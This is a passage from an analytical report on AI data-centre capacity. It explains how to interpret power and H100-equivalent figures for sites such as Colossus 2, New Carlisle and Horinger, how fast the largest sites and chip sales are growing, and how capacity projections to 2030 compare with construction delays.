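A "gigawatt data centre" in a headline can be a contract, a building site or halls full of working chips. To compare its power figure with those in the table, you need to know what stage the project has reached, what power the company is counting, and whether the figure covers one building or the whole campus.

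A contract reserves capacity, sometimes on chips that have already been counted. In June 2026, SpaceX signed an agreement giving Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-source models, immediate access to GB300 chips at Colossus 2, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Adding that deal to a world total that already includes Colossus 2 would count the same chips twice.

Even after construction starts, a site's planned size is a poor guide to how much has been built. An online list of large projects, *gigawatt site inventory*, gives 5,000 MW for the AI campus that G42, OpenAI and Oracle are building in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 200 MW. Epoch AI dates the opening of that phase to 1 December 2026, so 4% of the announced power was available by early December.

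A building may have its power and cooling equipment before it has working chips. Building 1 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin looked complete from above on 28 January 2026 but went into operation on 16 April, the date Microsoft gave in a post on X, according to Epoch AI. Heat is better evidence than appearance that chips are running. When the drone company RAAD filmed Prometheus in infrared on 31 August 2026, the roof vents of four tents glowed and those of two did not. The gas plant beside them was running at about 69% of capacity, close to the 67% of tents with glowing vents.

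DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that Amazon's $11 billion campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, "became fully operational" in October 2025 and would ultimately draw 2.2 GW. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) added that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips filled seven buildings and that Amazon planned 30.

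- Stage: the chips were running, but "fully operational" applied to seven of 30 buildings, or 23% of the plan.
- Watts: 2.2 GW is the power that the finished campus will draw, so it is probably facility power. At Amazon's assumed peak PUE of 1.2, that means about 1.8 GW of IT power, close to the 1.9 GW that Epoch AI projects for the site.
- Extent: the seven open buildings had 398 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW of facility power. That is 22% of the 2.2 GW.
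- Cost: Epoch AI estimates that the seven buildings and their chips cost $15.1 billion. The $11 billion therefore can't cover 30 buildings full of chips, and it probably leaves the chips out.

According to Epoch AI's timeline, the site had 18 open buildings and about 1.24 GW of facility power by late October 2026, 57% of the announced 2.2 GW.

Meta and Google each aimed to have 1 GW of AI computing in operation in central Ohio by the end of 2026, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power in early December, which means 810 to 950 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Meta was therefore short of its target in both IT and facility power, unless it also counts buildings that Epoch AI leaves out.

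### What one training run uses

A site's size limits the training runs it can host, but companies may not use a whole site for one run. Colossus 2 has at least four users, including Reflection AI. Another, the coding-tool company Cursor, used it for a reinforcement learning stage in training its Composer model, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Measured AI reports that SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor.

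Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so most figures are outsiders' estimates of the number of operations. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, gives about 4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, both released in 2025, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released later that year, took about 6 × 10²⁵, less than a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. Cursor's Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵.

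To see how much of a site such a run needs, divide the operations by the speed of the site:

Running time = operations ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed)

Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e, so its peak speed is 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that speed, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training operations would take about two days. Real jobs run well below peak, and at a third of peak speed the run would take six days. At the same fraction of peak, it would take about six weeks on the 200,000 H100e that Colossus 1 had in February 2025. Training GPT-5 would take about 26 hours on all of Abilene.

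A 90-day run on the whole of Colossus 2, at a third of peak speed, would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations, 15 times as many as training Grok 4 took. The one-third is a rough assumption, and the total is proportional to it.

The largest training run to date drew just over 100 MW, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart that uses data up to August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of models. That is about twenty times the power OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but about a twelfth of the IT power of Colossus 2. At 1.39 kW of IT power per chip, as at Colossus 1, 100 MW is enough for about 72,000 H100s.

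Both comparisons probably understate the largest runs of 2026. Poleg's chart uses the highest estimate in the database, so it would miss a larger run that has no estimate, and the 100 MW is best read as a minimum.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Companies divide the rest of their computing power between experiments, smaller training runs and serving users, but they seldom say how much goes to each. Converge Digest, for example, says that the 500,000 chips at New Carlisle were for "training and running" Anthropic's Claude, without giving a figure for each use.

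The size of a company's fleet roughly limits the share of its computing that its best-known training runs could have used. OpenAI's fleet had 0.6 GW of power at the end of 2024. If that was all IT power and all the chips were H100s, the fleet had about 430,000 of them. At a third of peak speed, it could have done all of GPT-4.5's training in 16 days and GPT-5's in under three. If the 0.6 GW was facility power, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 23 days and GPT-5 about four.

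On these assumptions, the final training of both models would have taken the fleet less than four weeks, or about 7% of a year. Older chips in the fleet would raise that share, while growth during 2025 would lower it, because the fleet was probably larger when GPT-5 was trained. Even if the true share were double, most of OpenAI's computing power would have gone to something other than these final runs. The calculation doesn't show how the rest was split between research and users.

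A company that opens a site twice as large doesn't necessarily train a model twice as large. It may instead run more experiments at once or serve more users.

### Training across several sites

A company can also use several sites for one run. The usual method extends the averaging that chips do inside a single building. With two sites, the chips at each site first average their proposed changes to the model. Each site then sends its single averaged set to the other, so the traffic between them depends on the size of the model and not on the number of chips.

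One set of changes to a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, is 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 trillion bits per second would send it in 0.16 seconds, and a link with a hundredth of that capacity would take 16 seconds. If each round of calculation takes ten seconds, the faster link adds less than 2% to the time and the slower one more than doubles it, unless the chips can do useful work during the transfer.

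Distance itself matters less for this method. Microsoft's Fairwater sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin are roughly 1,070 km apart, which light in optical fibre covers in about five thousandths of a second. Splitting a single copy of the model between the two states would be much slower, because chips would wait for messages from the other site many times in each round.

Epoch AI lists both Fairwater sites under one project, "Microsoft AI WAN" (a wide-area network links distant sites), and considers OpenAI a likely user of both. Together they have 1,005 MW of IT power and 1,215,000 H100e. As one cluster, they would rank second in computing power, ahead of Abilene. But Epoch AI counts them as two sites, and a shared network doesn't show that any training run has used all the chips at both.

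Google's position changes most when linked campuses are counted together. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of linked campuses as well as single ones, and put two Google groups at the top, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). One is around Omaha, Nebraska, and includes Council Bluffs, Iowa, and the other is around Columbus, Ohio. New Carlisle came fourth. But SemiAnalysis also counted ordinary cloud computing, and estimated that about 500 MW of the more than 1 GW at Google's Columbus sites was for AI.

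Epoch AI's June 2026 data puts Google's Columbus group at an estimated 517,000 H100e, with 220,000 at the Columbus site, 210,000 at New Albany and 87,000 at Lancaster. That was less than leading single sites such as New Carlisle had. Across 13 sites, however, Google had about 1.7 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 had at the time. A ranking of single sites is therefore a poor guide to the largest training run Google could attempt, which depends on the links between its campuses.

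### Why China's sites are smaller

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its computing power at about 7% of Colossus 2's. That share is based on the figure for Colossus 2 before the November revision, and falls to 5.5% with the new figure.

Cottier and Bye started from four buildings with dense cooling equipment, which they estimate could support 286 MW of IT power. They excluded a third zone of the campus, where nearly identical buildings have far fewer cooling towers. To decide which buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that turning fan blades leave in satellite images. Three of the four showed such signs.

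Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the running buildings at 170 MW. This is less than three quarters of 286 MW because Epoch AI also allows for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy of about 76% for the area. From Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

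Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 108,000 H100e and 221 MW. The H100e estimate was 123,000 until 4 December, and the current one is well within the range for Horinger, so this campus could easily be larger. Assumptions about which chips a site uses can also change such estimates drastically, as they did for Wuhu. Epoch AI's June data put Alibaba's site at Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* now puts it at 32,000, on the assumption that it uses H20s.

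Horinger has about a seventh of Colossus 2's power and gets 40% as much computing power from each megawatt (476 H100e against 1,184). China has plenty of electricity, so the gap is mainly due to the supply and quality of its chips. Huawei's chips perform worse than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them, so its total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). US export controls limit both the performance of Huawei's chips and the number it can make. Epoch AI identifies the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as Huawei's main constraint in 2026.

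Putting more Ascend 910Cs in one place would not close the gap. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, according to the estimate Cottier and Bye use. Together they equal about 690,000 H100e, less than Microsoft has at Fairwater Atlanta alone.

Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those were 910Cs, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, less than half of Horinger's total.

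## How to measure the growth of AI computing power

Claims about the growth of AI computing power may refer to the largest single site, the world's installed compute or the computation used in the largest training run, which have grown at different rates. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Computation in the largest training runs doubled about every five months, on average, after 2020, but the known record has risen much more slowly since mid-2025.

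Some sources give growth as a doubling time and others as a factor per year. To convert between them:

Doubling time = months elapsed × log 2 ÷ log (end value ÷ start value)

Growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of seven months means growth of 3.3 times a year, nine months means 2.5 times, and twelve months means 2 times. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies a quantity by 36, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 16.

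### The largest site

In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of record-holders, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e on 2 September 2024 and Prometheus had 760,000 H100e on 28 May 2026. The record grew 7.6-fold in 20.8 months, which is 2.9 doublings, or one every 7.1 months on average. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all ten records and finds growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, or one doubling every seven months.

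The next table repeats the calculation with other start and end points.

| Start | End | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024: 100,000 H100e | 28 May 2026: 760,000 H100e | 7.6× | 20.8 | 7.1 months |
| 11 August 2024: 80,000 | 28 May 2026: 760,000 | 9.5× | 21.5 | 6.6 months |
| 17 February 2025: 200,000 | 28 May 2026: 760,000 | 3.8× | 15.3 | 7.9 months |
| 2 September 2024: 100,000 | 28 May 2026: 686,000 (revised) | 6.9× | 20.8 | 7.5 months |
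| 2 September 2024: 100,000 | 15 June 2026: 1,112,000 | 11.1× | 21.4 | 6.2 months |
| 2 September 2024: 100,000 | 5 December 2026: 1,475,000 | 14.8× | 27.1 | 7.0 months |

The fourth row uses New Carlisle's 686,000 H100e because Epoch AI has since withdrawn the figure for Prometheus. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 before and after the November revision. All six results are between six and eight months, so "about seven months" is a fair summary.

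Estimates of the doubling time vary because the record rises in steps. On the June list, the record was 490,000 H100e on 22 March 2026 and 690,000 the next day. Measured from September 2024, the doubling time is 8.1 months if the period ends on 22 March and 6.7 months if it ends a day later. A fit to all ten records is less sensitive to the choice of day, but ten is still a small sample.

To test how much errors in its estimates could affect the trend, Epoch AI randomly changed the size and opening date of each site 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90% of the results showed growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or doubling times of about ten to five months. The test assumed that 80% of the record sizes were within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, but the withdrawn Prometheus figure was 1.8 times the current estimate for that date. Estimation errors tend to push the record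 up, because a site is more likely to top the list if analysts have overestimated its size.

The growth rate also depends on the unit. Between September 2024 and December 2026, the record in H100e rose from 100,000 at Colossus 1 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2, doubling every 7.0 months. From the first site to the second, the number of chips rose from 100,000 to 585,000, doubling every 10.6 months, and IT power rose from 139 to 1,246 MW, doubling every 8.6 months.

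Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a slower rate for power, one doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI published that figure in September 2026, before raising its estimate for Colossus 2. The rate probably also depends on the starting point, since Colossus 1 may not have had the most power in 2024, and a higher starting figure would mean slower growth since. Google's chips of the time drew about 1.1 kW per H100e, against 0.7 kW for an H100, according to Epoch AI's sales data. If Google's Papillion site used those chips, its 80,000 H100e needed about 160 MW.

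### Installed compute, from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates the world's installed compute from sales. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it starts with the revenue from AI chips that the company reports every quarter. It splits the revenue between chip models, mostly on the basis of Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. Its estimate for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 corresponds to this calculation:

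$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip = 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip = 1.37 million H100e

The 90% range is 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e. If the average price were 10% lower than estimated, Nvidia would have sold 11% more chips. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025, and Epoch AI compares its model with those totals.

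The method is weaker for other makers. Epoch AI estimates Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon it has only indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports, although the known Trainium sites set a minimum. It has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take those ranges too literally. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom.

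Adding up quarterly sales gives the total sold. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this hardly affects the total. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up only about 2% of it.

The lag between sale and use matters more. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold through 2025 but only 16 million were operating at the end of the year, assuming its usual lag of one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the figure would be about 13 million. A constant lag doesn't change the growth rate, but if the lag lengthens, for instance because buildings or power are late, operating compute grows more slowly than sales.

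### From 15 million to about 40 million

Published totals for AI chip sales differ by millions of H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the cumulative total at more than 15 million. By June, Epoch AI's figure for sales through the end of 2025 was 20.2 million.

About half of the gap arises because the data available in January didn't cover the whole fourth quarter. The Nvidia figures ended on 26 October 2025 and the Google figures on 2 November, so the fourth-quarter table had only 180,000 B300s, a third of the previous quarter's number. Extending October's sales rate to the end of December and including a quarter of AMD sales adds about 2.6 million H100e. The rest of the gap presumably comes from rounding ("more than 15 million") and later revisions.

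If 16 million H100e had been sold by the end of September 2025, and the total grew 2.6-fold over the next year, as Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* suggests, about 42 million had been sold by the end of September 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, all of these would be running by the end of December 2026.

Epoch AI's database of sites gives a rough check. The 99 sites it tracks have nearly 16 GW of IT power, which is equivalent to 17 million H100e at the average of the five largest sites, about 1,100 H100e per MW. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's operating AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 38 million. This agrees with the result from the sales data partly because the coverage estimate relies on the same data. About 40 million H100e in operation is a reasonable figure for early December 2026.

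### How fast sales are growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI found that computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* put the rate at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rates differ mainly because only the January fit includes 2023, when sales, led by the new H100, grew roughly six-fold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

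The January rate is probably also a little too high because the data starts in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In Epoch AI's table, those three makers account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, though more than half of that comes from uncertain estimates for Amazon. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the growth rate would fall from 3.3 to about 3.0 times a year. However, Epoch AI says they accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024 and that the effect on growth is likely to be minimal.

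Both rates measure growth in quarterly chip sales, although people often quote them as growth in the total sold. Sales and the total grow at different rates when sales growth changes. After a surge, the total keeps growing faster than sales for some time, because the latest quarters are large compared with everything sold before. This may be why the total still grew 2.6-fold in the latest year while sales grew about 2.5-fold.

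Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter that closed in July.

### What the site database covers

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its site database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and coverage of about 15%. Coverage was 26% at the end of March 2026 and 44% in mid-September, when the database had 86 sites.

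For this reason, comparing the database's totals at two dates is a bad way to measure growth. The total was about 2.5 million H100e in November 2025 and, by the estimate above, about 17 million in December 2026. That is nearly a seven-fold increase in 13 months, but much of it came from Epoch AI adding existing sites to the database.

The interval is wide because coverage is one estimate divided by another. If the sites' 17 million H100e were exact, the interval would imply a world total between 22 million and 58 million. A total near 22 million is hard to believe, because chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so errors in the site estimates must account for part of the range.

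Gaps in Epoch AI's data affect the record for the largest site much less than the world total, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first. It expects few larger ones to be missing, although it could have missed one outside the United States. Many sites under 100 MW are probably missing, but these affect only the total.

### Why an earlier study found slower growth

The 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. The study's rate happens to match the growth rate of quarterly chip sales since 2024, but it describes individual systems over a longer and mostly earlier period.

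The difference is partly due to the periods covered. Record sites since August 2024 belong to a building boom that began after ChatGPT, and most of the study's data comes from before it. Chip sales show a similar pattern. An older Epoch AI estimate puts growth in Nvidia's total computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019, well below the 3.3-fold rate for all makers since 2022.

Another difference is that the study covered more than 500 individual systems, each with at least 1% of the performance of the system that was leading when it started up, while Epoch AI's site figures cover whole campuses. As companies build more clusters side by side, the largest campus can grow faster than the largest cluster.

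A third possible reason is incomplete coverage. The study captured an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity because it relied on public information. It would have understated growth if it missed more of the largest systems in later years than in earlier ones, but nobody knows whether that happened.

### More chips, better chips and more power

Computing power is the number of chips, multiplied by the power each one draws, multiplied by the computing power per watt. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the power needs and hardware costs of leading systems doubled every year. The newsletter Superintelligence reports in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* that the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year. Dividing the growth in power needs by the growth in chips gives the growth in power per chip, and dividing the growth in computing power by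 the growth in power needs gives the growth in computing power per watt. The table compares these rates with the growth from Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 in December 2026.

| Growth per year | Leading systems, 2019–2025 | Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| IT power per chip | about 1.25× | 1.2× |
| Computing power per watt | about 1.25× | 1.25× |
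| Total computing power | 2.5× | 3.3× |

The chips improved at about the same rate in both columns. Nearly all of the extra growth since 2024 came from putting more chips on one site. The comparison covers only one pair of sites, both using Nvidia chips, and the figures for Colossus 2 are estimates.

The number of Google's chips delivered per quarter doubled in under three years, while their total computing power grew 24-fold because the average chip became 12 times as powerful. In the fourth quarter of 2023, Google received about 400,000 chips, totalling 84,000 H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000, totalling 2 million H100e, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Part of the increase in power per chip came from Google's move to larger chips, since most of the 2023 chips were a small model of about 0.2 H100e each.

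The split between more chips and more powerful chips can look different over a single quarter. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and about 70% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from shipping more chips. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth a year, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

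Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time, so spending on chips grows at roughly the same rate as their power. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, an H100 costs about $36 per watt of chip power and a B300 about $31. Buyers gain mainly because newer chips do more computing per watt. A B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e, compared with $25,000 for an H100.

### The largest training run

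Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the computation used to train frontier language models in its database had grown about five-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, it doubles roughly every five months. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports the same doubling time from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Our World in Data puts growth at 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for a broader group of "notable" models, including those that set a new record or had many users.

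Training computation has grown about twice as fast per year as the performance of leading supercomputers. A company can train a larger model on the same cluster by running the job for longer, using more of the chips or keeping them busier. These gains are limited because a run can use no more than all the chips at full speed, and a model that takes years to train is out of date by the time it is finished.

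The latest training records are well below the long-term trend of five-fold growth a year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶. The record therefore grew 1.9-fold in 14 months, or doubled about every 15 months. On the long-term trend, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷. Over roughly the same period, the computing power of the largest site rose nearly five-fold, from 300,000 H100e at New Carlisle to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2. At a third of peak speed, all of Colossus 2 could train GPT-6 Astra in about 11 days.

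The slowdown may be smaller than it looks. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is from Anthropic, which uses New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2, so the list may well lack some of the largest runs.

The power used for training has grown more slowly than the number of operations, because chips do more work per watt and runs have become longer. Space War, again citing the AI Index, reports that training power doubles roughly every year. Poleg's chart suggests a slower pace. It shows a twenty-fold rise since GPT-3 was trained in 2020, which is 4.3 doublings in five or six years, or one every 14 to 17 months. The chart's figure for the largest run is a minimum, so the pace may be faster.

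## How to project capacity on the ground to 2030

Forecasters project data-centre capacity in two ways. Adding up the sites that companies are already building works for about two to three years ahead. Extending the past growth rate gives a figure for any date but ignores whether anyone could build that much. For the largest single site, the two methods differ by about a quarter in November 2027 and by a factor of more than three at the end of 2028.

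### Adding up sites under construction

The first method starts with a list of every site where construction has begun, with its expected size and opening date. The largest site on the list at each date is the projected record. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. This rule excludes most announcements that come to nothing, but it also limits how far ahead the list reaches. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though the largest can take longer. Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at between 1 and 3.6 years. Many sites that will open in 2029 or 2030 are therefore not on any list yet.

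In June 2026 the last entry on Epoch AI's list was Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, projected to reach 3.7 million H100e on 1 January 2028. The record as of June 2026 was 760,000 H100e, dated 28 May. Growth from that record to Hyperion's projected capacity would be 4.9-fold in 19.1 months, or a doubling every 8.4 months, compared with a past doubling time of about seven months.

Part of this slowdown may come from the method, since companies can enlarge sites or start new ones after the list's date. In July, Meta announced that it would expand Hyperion from 2 GW to 5 GW, according to ServerNews' *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (2026), but Epoch AI's projection for the site still stops at about 2 GW. The June list also stopped in April 2028, a month before Epoch AI now expects Microsoft to open nine new buildings in Wisconsin with 3.6 million H100e. However, Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could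 set a record by expanding and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the past trend through 2028.

The other explanation is that construction of the largest sites really is slowing. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now estimates that the site will open at the end of 2028, a year later than it estimated in June, with 2.8 million H100e. The table lists the largest planned sites, with Epoch AI's estimates from different months of 2026.

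| Site | Expected date | H100e | IT power | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (current size) | open | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | November |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | not given | June |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million | not given | June |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2,263 MW | July |
| Stargate New Mexico | late 2028 | 5.1 million | 1,750 MW | September (power: November) |
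| Hyperion, first stage | end of 2028 | 2.8 million | 1,117 MW | November |
| Hyperion, second stage | end of 2029 | 5.2 million | 2,064 MW | November |

The New Mexico figure for computing power comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Another site for OpenAI, in Shackelford County, Texas, should reach 4.2 million H100e and 2 GW in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. If every date holds, the record will double about every 11 months measured from now to May 2028, or every 13 months measured from now to late 2028.

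Much of this growth comes from better chips. The first stage of Hyperion would need less power than Colossus 2 already has but provide almost twice the computing power. Epoch AI's projections for 2028 and 2029 imply 2,400 to 2,900 H100e per megawatt in new buildings, compared with 1,184 at Colossus 2. If the next generation of chips arrives late or in small numbers, capacity in H100e will be lower than projected even if every building opens on time.

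### Extending the trend

The second method needs only a starting value and a doubling time:

Future value = current value × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

Colossus 2 is a good starting point because it is almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted in June, starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and grows 3.3-fold a year, which gives 1.48 million in early December 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,475,000.

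If capacity doubles every seven months, the largest site would have about 8 million H100e in May 2028 and 17 million at the end of 2028. The largest sites on the construction list for those dates have 4.5 million and 5.1 million. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for 8 April 2028 is 4.8 million to 11 million, so Fairwater Wisconsin, at 4.5 million, would be below the range even if it opened on schedule a month later.

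If the trend continues, a single site would have 186 million H100e by the end of 2030, more than four times the computing power of all the AI chips now running in the world. If computing power per watt kept improving 1.25-fold a year, that site would need about 63 GW of IT power, nearly six times New York City's peak demand. Small errors in the growth rate also compound into large ones over four years. Growth in Epoch AI's simulations ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would put the site at between 44 million and 1.1 billion H100e.

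Extending the trend in power gives a less extreme result. According to Epoch AI's summary, the 2025 study of AI supercomputers projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In the study, power doubled every year. At that rate, its figure of about 300 MW in March 2025 would grow to roughly 1 GW by December 2026, and Colossus 2 is already about a quarter above that. A 9 GW site would still be four times the size of the largest Epoch AI now lists.

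### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts with Epoch's latest estimates, using a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 for sites that have not reached 1 GW.

| Forecast in November 2025 | Latest estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle: 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2: 1 GW in February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months late |
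| Fairwater Atlanta: about 1 GW in March 2026 | 760–890 MW since June | 11–24% short |
| Prometheus: 1 GW in May 2026 | 810–950 MW in early December | more than 6 months late |
| Abilene: 1 GW in July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months late |
| Colossus 2: 1.4 million H100e in 2026 | 1.475 million | 5% above |
| Fairwater Wisconsin: 5 million H100e in September 2027 | 4.5 million in May 2028 | 9% smaller, 8 months late |
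| Hyperion: first phase in January 2028 | end of 2028 | about 12 months late |
| Hyperion: 5 million H100e, no date | 5.2 million at the end of 2029 | 5% above |

Every forecast opening date was too early, but most of the forecast sizes were fairly accurate. The Atlanta forecast missed because the original size estimate was too high, not because of a delay. All four of Microsoft's buildings there have been open since June, and Epoch AI projects no further growth for the site. The Colossus 2 forecast looks accurate, but that result is less certain because until 27 November Epoch AI put the site at 1,112,000 H100e, 21% below the forecast.

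The June list was hardly more accurate, over a much shorter period. New Carlisle was due to reach 820,000 H100e on 21 June but did so on 19 October. Prometheus was due to have 1 million on 1 October but had 770,000 in early December. QTS Cedar Rapids was due to open on 15 November with 990,000 H100e, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but it is still not among the top six. Abilene reached its forecast size on the forecast day, although nobody has confirmed the opening.

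A reasonable correction is to add about four months to opening dates within the next year and eight to twelve months to later dates. With eight months added, Fairwater Wisconsin would reach its full size in January 2029, and the record would double about every 16 months until then.

### What could hold construction back

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data-centre projects due that year, with 16 GW of new demand, and estimated that 30–50% of them would open late because of power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios reported that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. A project that had not started by February could hardly open by December.

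SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data-centre capacity, replied that its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed little in six months, by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build for themselves in North America and by under 5% for sites they rent. Both findings can be true, because a forecaster who never believed the announced dates has little to revise. Sightline's list also seems to have missed a lot. AI chips equivalent to about 24 million H100s started running in 2026, and they need roughly 22 GW, which is more than the capacity of the whole list, though some of the chips probably went into existing buildings.

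A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* puts the capacity gap at PJM, the largest American grid operator, at 6,831 MW, about as much power as four sites like Colossus 2 would use, including cooling. The shortage varies by region. The grid operator in Wisconsin planned for 1,480 MW of load from Microsoft in 2026, about three times what the company's one open building there can use.

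Companies that can't wait for a grid connection build their own power plants. xAI's Colossus sites have a 1.2 GW gas plant that was built in months, according to Measured AI. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas plants that developers plan to dedicate to data centres, about five times the IT power of all the AI chips running today. Utilities and power companies are adding another 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants to the grid, largely for data centres.

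Turbine makers can't deliver that much quickly. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had about 80 GW of orders and reservations at the end of 2025 and aimed to build 20 GW a year from mid-2026, a queue of about four years. Smaller engines are available sooner, but they don't suit the largest sites well. At Hyperion, the first three buildings looked complete by September 2026 and their cooling was nearly in place, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to finish two gas plants with 1,508 MW next door. Epoch's estimate is cautious, because Meta could start some buildings earlier on other power.

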